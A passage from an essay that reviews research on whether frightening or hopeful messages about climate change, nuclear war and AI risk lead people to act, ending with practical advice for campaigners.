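Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of climate messages in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. One intervention was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about food and emissions on social media.

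Participants could also search pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree for each page completed, up to eight. The task was deliberately dull so that helping the environment would take some effort.

The doom message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, the most of the eleven interventions, and increased it even among people who doubted climate change. But people who read it seemed to plant fewer trees than the control group. It also reduced support for climate policy among people with low or moderate belief in climate change.

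Despair may explain why some interventions reduced tree-planting, since planting a tree may seem pointless to someone who has just read that the climate is collapsing. Participants may instead have run out of patience. The interventions that reduced tree-planting took the longest, and some of them weren't very gloomy, such as writing a letter for a child to read in the future. Some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for time, so impatience probably isn't the whole explanation.

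No intervention, including the more hopeful ones, led people to plant more trees than the control group. There was little room for improvement, since 53% of the control group completed all eight pages. One hopeful intervention did increase support for climate policy by giving examples of people solving problems together, including the repair of the ozone layer. The letter to a future child increased that support the most, by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale.

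Smaller studies also suggest that getting attention is easier than getting action. In two studies of how people respond to images of climate change, O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009, *Fear Won't Do It*) found that frightening images attracted attention but generally didn't make people feel personally involved. Images that made the problem seem important also tended to make people feel powerless, while ordinary pictures of things they could do at home made them feel more able to help. The studies measured how engaged people felt, so they can't show what anyone did afterwards.

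The effect of fear may also depend on the arguments that accompany it. Anneloes Meijnders and colleagues ran one of the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues included, on the risks of carbon dioxide. A frightening message had an effect of 0.47 when the arguments for acting were strong and −0.27 when they were weak. Each comparison involved only 54 people, so chance may explain part of the difference.

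### Does distress make people give up?

In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, including Finland and Nigeria. According to *Hope and Fear*, a later survey of adolescents in northern California, 59% of Hickman's respondents were very or extremely worried about climate change, 75% thought the future was frightening and 39% were hesitant to have children. More than half agreed that humanity was doomed, and about 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives.

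These figures are good evidence that climate change distresses many young people. They don't show that this distress makes young people give up, because the survey asked about thoughts and feelings and didn't measure action. Distress was also greater among those who thought their governments were failing to respond, so some of it may have been anger at inaction.

Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) surveyed about 12,000 people in 32 countries, most of them students. People with stronger negative feelings about climate change reported worse mental wellbeing in 31 countries, more environmentally friendly behaviour in 24 and more activism in 12. So distress often goes together with action, but it seems to be more consistently linked to worse wellbeing. These are correlations between people's own reports, and activists may be distressed partly because they know more about the problem.

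Feeling powerless is also different from believing that nothing can help. In *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, 91% of young people were worried about the effects of climate change and 71.5% didn't believe their own actions were making a difference. Yet they rated "powerless" among their strongest emotions and "hopeless" among their weakest. Someone who feels more powerless than hopeless may still act if she thinks enough other people will.

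#### People who expect the end of the world

Pinker worried that people who expect doom will stop trying to prevent it. Matthew Billet and colleagues tested something close to this in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, using six pilot studies and a survey of 1,409 Americans, nearly a third of whom thought the world would end within their lifetime. The researchers asked respondents how soon they expected the end, what would cause it, whether they could influence it, and whether it would ultimately be good or bad.

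UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought the end of the world was near and that humans were causing it saw global threats as more dangerous and supported more extreme action against them. People who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support prevention. So expecting doom doesn't seem to make people passive in general, though believing that humans have no control over it might.

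Billet told the university that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. His survey provides little evidence for this, since people who expected a human-caused catastrophe were more supportive of action. But it is easy to support extreme action in a survey, and the study didn't measure whether anyone acted.

Billet told DW that people who believe that they have a personal role in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow can tolerate threats that distress others. That tolerance might help an activist keep working for years, or it might make a preventable disaster seem acceptable. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the evidence on end-times beliefs and climate attitudes as mixed, and discusses a study in which young evangelicals saw the apocalypse as a chance for renewal.

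### Constructive hope and denial

The psychologist Maria Ojala distinguishes two kinds of hope about climate change. Constructive hope comes from facing the problem and trusting that people, including oneself, can do something about it. Hope based on denial comes from thinking that the problem is exaggerated or isn't real. Both make people feel better about the future, so asking people only whether they are hopeful would not distinguish the two.

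In *Hope and climate change* (2012), Ojala surveyed 723 teenagers and 381 young adults in Sweden. Those with more constructive hope reported more environmentally friendly behaviour, even after she accounted for their values, their knowledge and the influence of people around them. Those whose hope came from denial reported less. These are correlations, and the behaviour may partly cause the hope, because someone who already cycles to work and saves energy has some reason to think people can change.

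Playing down climate change was quite common among Swedish adolescents in 2009. In a survey that year, discussed in *Investigating perspectives and emotions on climate change among children and adolescents*, 38% said they worried about it little or not at all. Young people interviewed in the Galápagos thirteen years later didn't play it down, but they often made fatalistic remarks. Neither playing the problem down nor fatalism resembles constructive hope.

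Good news can also reduce the wish to act. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016) gave 431 Americans an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral account of progress in cutting carbon emissions. The optimistic account motivated people less than the pessimistic one, partly because it left them feeling less at risk and less distressed. They found no sign that it compensated by making people more confident that action would work. The study measured how motivated people said they were, not whether they acted.

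The optimistic message was about how well things were already going. A message about how good the future could be if people acted might have a different effect, since it gives nobody a reason to relax. Pinker's graphs of human progress are closer to the first kind, and most existential hope is closer to the second.

### Dreaming about a good future

Gabriele Oettingen, a psychologist at New York University, has found that expecting success and daydreaming about it often have opposite effects. For a 2002 paper with Doris Mayer, she followed German graduates who were looking for work. Those who expected to find a good job did better over the next two years, but those who often had pleasant fantasies about finding one sent fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less.

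People who fantasise might just be less hard-working to begin with, so Oettingen and Heather Kappes ran experiments in 2011. They asked some participants to imagine a future in which everything went perfectly. These participants felt less energetic than the others, and their blood pressure, which rises when people prepare for effort, was lower. In one experiment, students who had imagined an ideal week got less done that week. Oettingen thinks this happens because people partly enjoy the success in advance and relax as though they had already achieved it.

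Her remedy, called mental contrasting, is to imagine the good outcome first and then the main obstacle to it. A student might imagine getting a top mark in mathematics and then picture herself putting off her homework to watch videos. Picturing both makes her treat the top mark as a problem to solve rather than a dream.

In a 2001 study, Oettingen and colleagues tried mental contrasting, which means thinking about both success and the obstacles to it, with vocational students studying mathematics. They then asked the students' teachers about their effort over the next two weeks. Students who used mental contrasting worked hard if they expected to succeed and eased off if they didn't. Expectations made much less difference for students who thought only about success or only about the obstacles. So mental contrasting helps people put effort into goals they think they can reach, but can lead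 them to give up on those they think they can't.

This would be a serious drawback for anyone who used it to pursue a goal as large as preventing human extinction. A person who contrasts a wonderful future with the power of AI companies may reasonably conclude that she can't make a difference, and give up. She would do better to choose a goal she could achieve, such as persuading her union to take a position on AI safety or writing one good research paper.

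Later researchers have mostly combined mental contrasting with specific plans of the form "if this obstacle comes up, I will do that". In 2021 Guoxia Wang and colleagues pooled 21 studies of this combination, covering almost 16,000 people, and found an average effect size of 0.34 on how well people achieved their goals. This is slightly larger than the effect of frightening messages, and more impressive because the studies measured achievement, but the goals were personal ones such as studying and exercise.

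#### Imagining a better society

In *Functions of Utopia* (2018), Julian Fernando and colleagues studied the effects of imagining an ideal society, which brings these ideas closer to existential hope. In one study, people asked to do this became more willing to criticise their own society and help change it. A further study suggested that the benefit came from comparing the ideal with society as it is, a form of mental contrasting.

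If that is right, how people imagine a good future matters a lot. Foresight's 2023 workshop scenarios mostly leave out the obstacles, so they are close to the daydreams that lowered effort in Oettingen's experiments. Its later pathways to 2035 include some obstacles and are more likely to help. But Fernando and colleagues measured intentions, and nobody knows whether reading about a better society makes people work for one a year later.

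### How much of this applies to nuclear war and AI?

Very little of this evidence concerns nuclear war or AI, and it may not apply to them. A smoker who is frightened into quitting greatly reduces her own risk of lung cancer, but someone who writes to a politician about nuclear weapons or AI doesn't noticeably reduce her own risk. To have a reason to act, she also has to care about other people's safety and believe that many others will act. The same is true of acting on climate change, and in the 63-country test no message made people work harder.

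A small 1965 experiment, also included in the review by Tannenbaum and colleagues, compared threats to different groups. A threat to the listener's family changed attitudes strongly (0.84), a threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01), and a threat to the listener backfired (−0.52). Each comparison had fewer than 30 people, so this is very weak evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that a threat to all of humanity will automatically motivate people most.

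In 1987, Susan Fiske reviewed psychological research on attitudes to nuclear war. She found that most Americans rarely worried about nuclear war and did nothing to prevent it, although they expected not to survive one and most favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons. Activists worried more and were more confident that political action could work. This fits the idea that people need both concern and a belief that acting will help in order to act, but activism may also have made the activists more confident.

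Surveys about AI mostly measure how people feel. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only about 10% were more excited than concerned. Pew's question covers everything from job losses to fake videos, so it doesn't measure how many people fear extinction. Hoes and Gilardi tested extinction headlines in an experiment, but they measured how people rated AI's harms, not whether anyone acted.

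A better experiment would randomly show people a frightening account of AI, a hopeful one, or a combination of the two, with or without a suggestion of something specific they could do. Researchers would then record whether people wrote to a politician or donated money, and check again some months later. This would be cheap compared with what campaigners already spend on messages.

### How much worry is useful?

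A moderate amount of worry is probably enough for most people. In the fear experiments, very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones, though the experiments didn't measure how much worry is right for any one person. Worry is useful when it leads someone to learn about a danger and choose something to do about it. After that, more worry is likely to disturb their sleep without making anyone safer.

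The nephew described earlier, who reads about nuclear war but never donates, worries far more than is useful. He could picture a world with fewer nuclear weapons, notice that he always puts off donating until he has read one more article, and set up a monthly payment tonight. He would only have to set it up once, and frightening messages worked better for actions people had to take only once. He could then read much less, since the payments would continue even if he stopped being frightened.

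Too little worry can also be a problem. Someone who is calm because she thinks scientists invented the danger has hope based on denial, and so has little reason to act. But a person may not need to worry more if she is calm because she has decided what to do and is doing it.

Worry that stops someone working, sleeping or seeing friends is harmful, even if it helps the cause. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* notes that intense anxiety can sometimes lead to paralysis, while anxiety accompanied by hope and ways of coping may motivate people. In *Psycho-social factors associated with climate distress, hope and behavioural intentions*, young people in the UK who worried more about climate change also worried more about other things. Some people may therefore need help with anxiety in general more than better news about the climate.

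### What campaigners can do with this

Campaigners should first decide what they want people to do, because a message that gets people to share an article may not get them to do anything harder. A frightening message is a reasonable way to spread news of a danger among people who are already concerned, but a poor way to win sceptics' support for a climate policy, since the doom message reduced their support.

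A campaign that uses fear should explain why the danger affects the reader and ask for a specific, one-time action. "Email your representative before Thursday's vote on this bill" is better than "Stay engaged". A hopeful campaign should also name the obstacle. "We could cure most diseases with AI" encourages people to wait. Adding "but no law yet requires companies to test it properly" gives them something to change.

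When campaigners tell people that action will work, the claim has to be true. A campaign against smoking can promise that quitting helps, but nobody can honestly promise that an email will prevent an AI catastrophe. A campaigner can truthfully say that legislators count the emails they receive, or that public pressure helped end nuclear testing in the atmosphere. If she promises more and nothing changes, her supporters may conclude that acting is useless.

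She should also test her messages, because experts are bad at guessing which ones will work. Vlasceanu and colleagues report that behavioural scientists predicted the climate interventions' effects on tree-planting no better than a simple rule that nothing would have any effect. Major environmental organisations encourage people to calculate their carbon footprints, but *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a newer comparison of many strategies, reports that telling people their footprint didn't change what they did.
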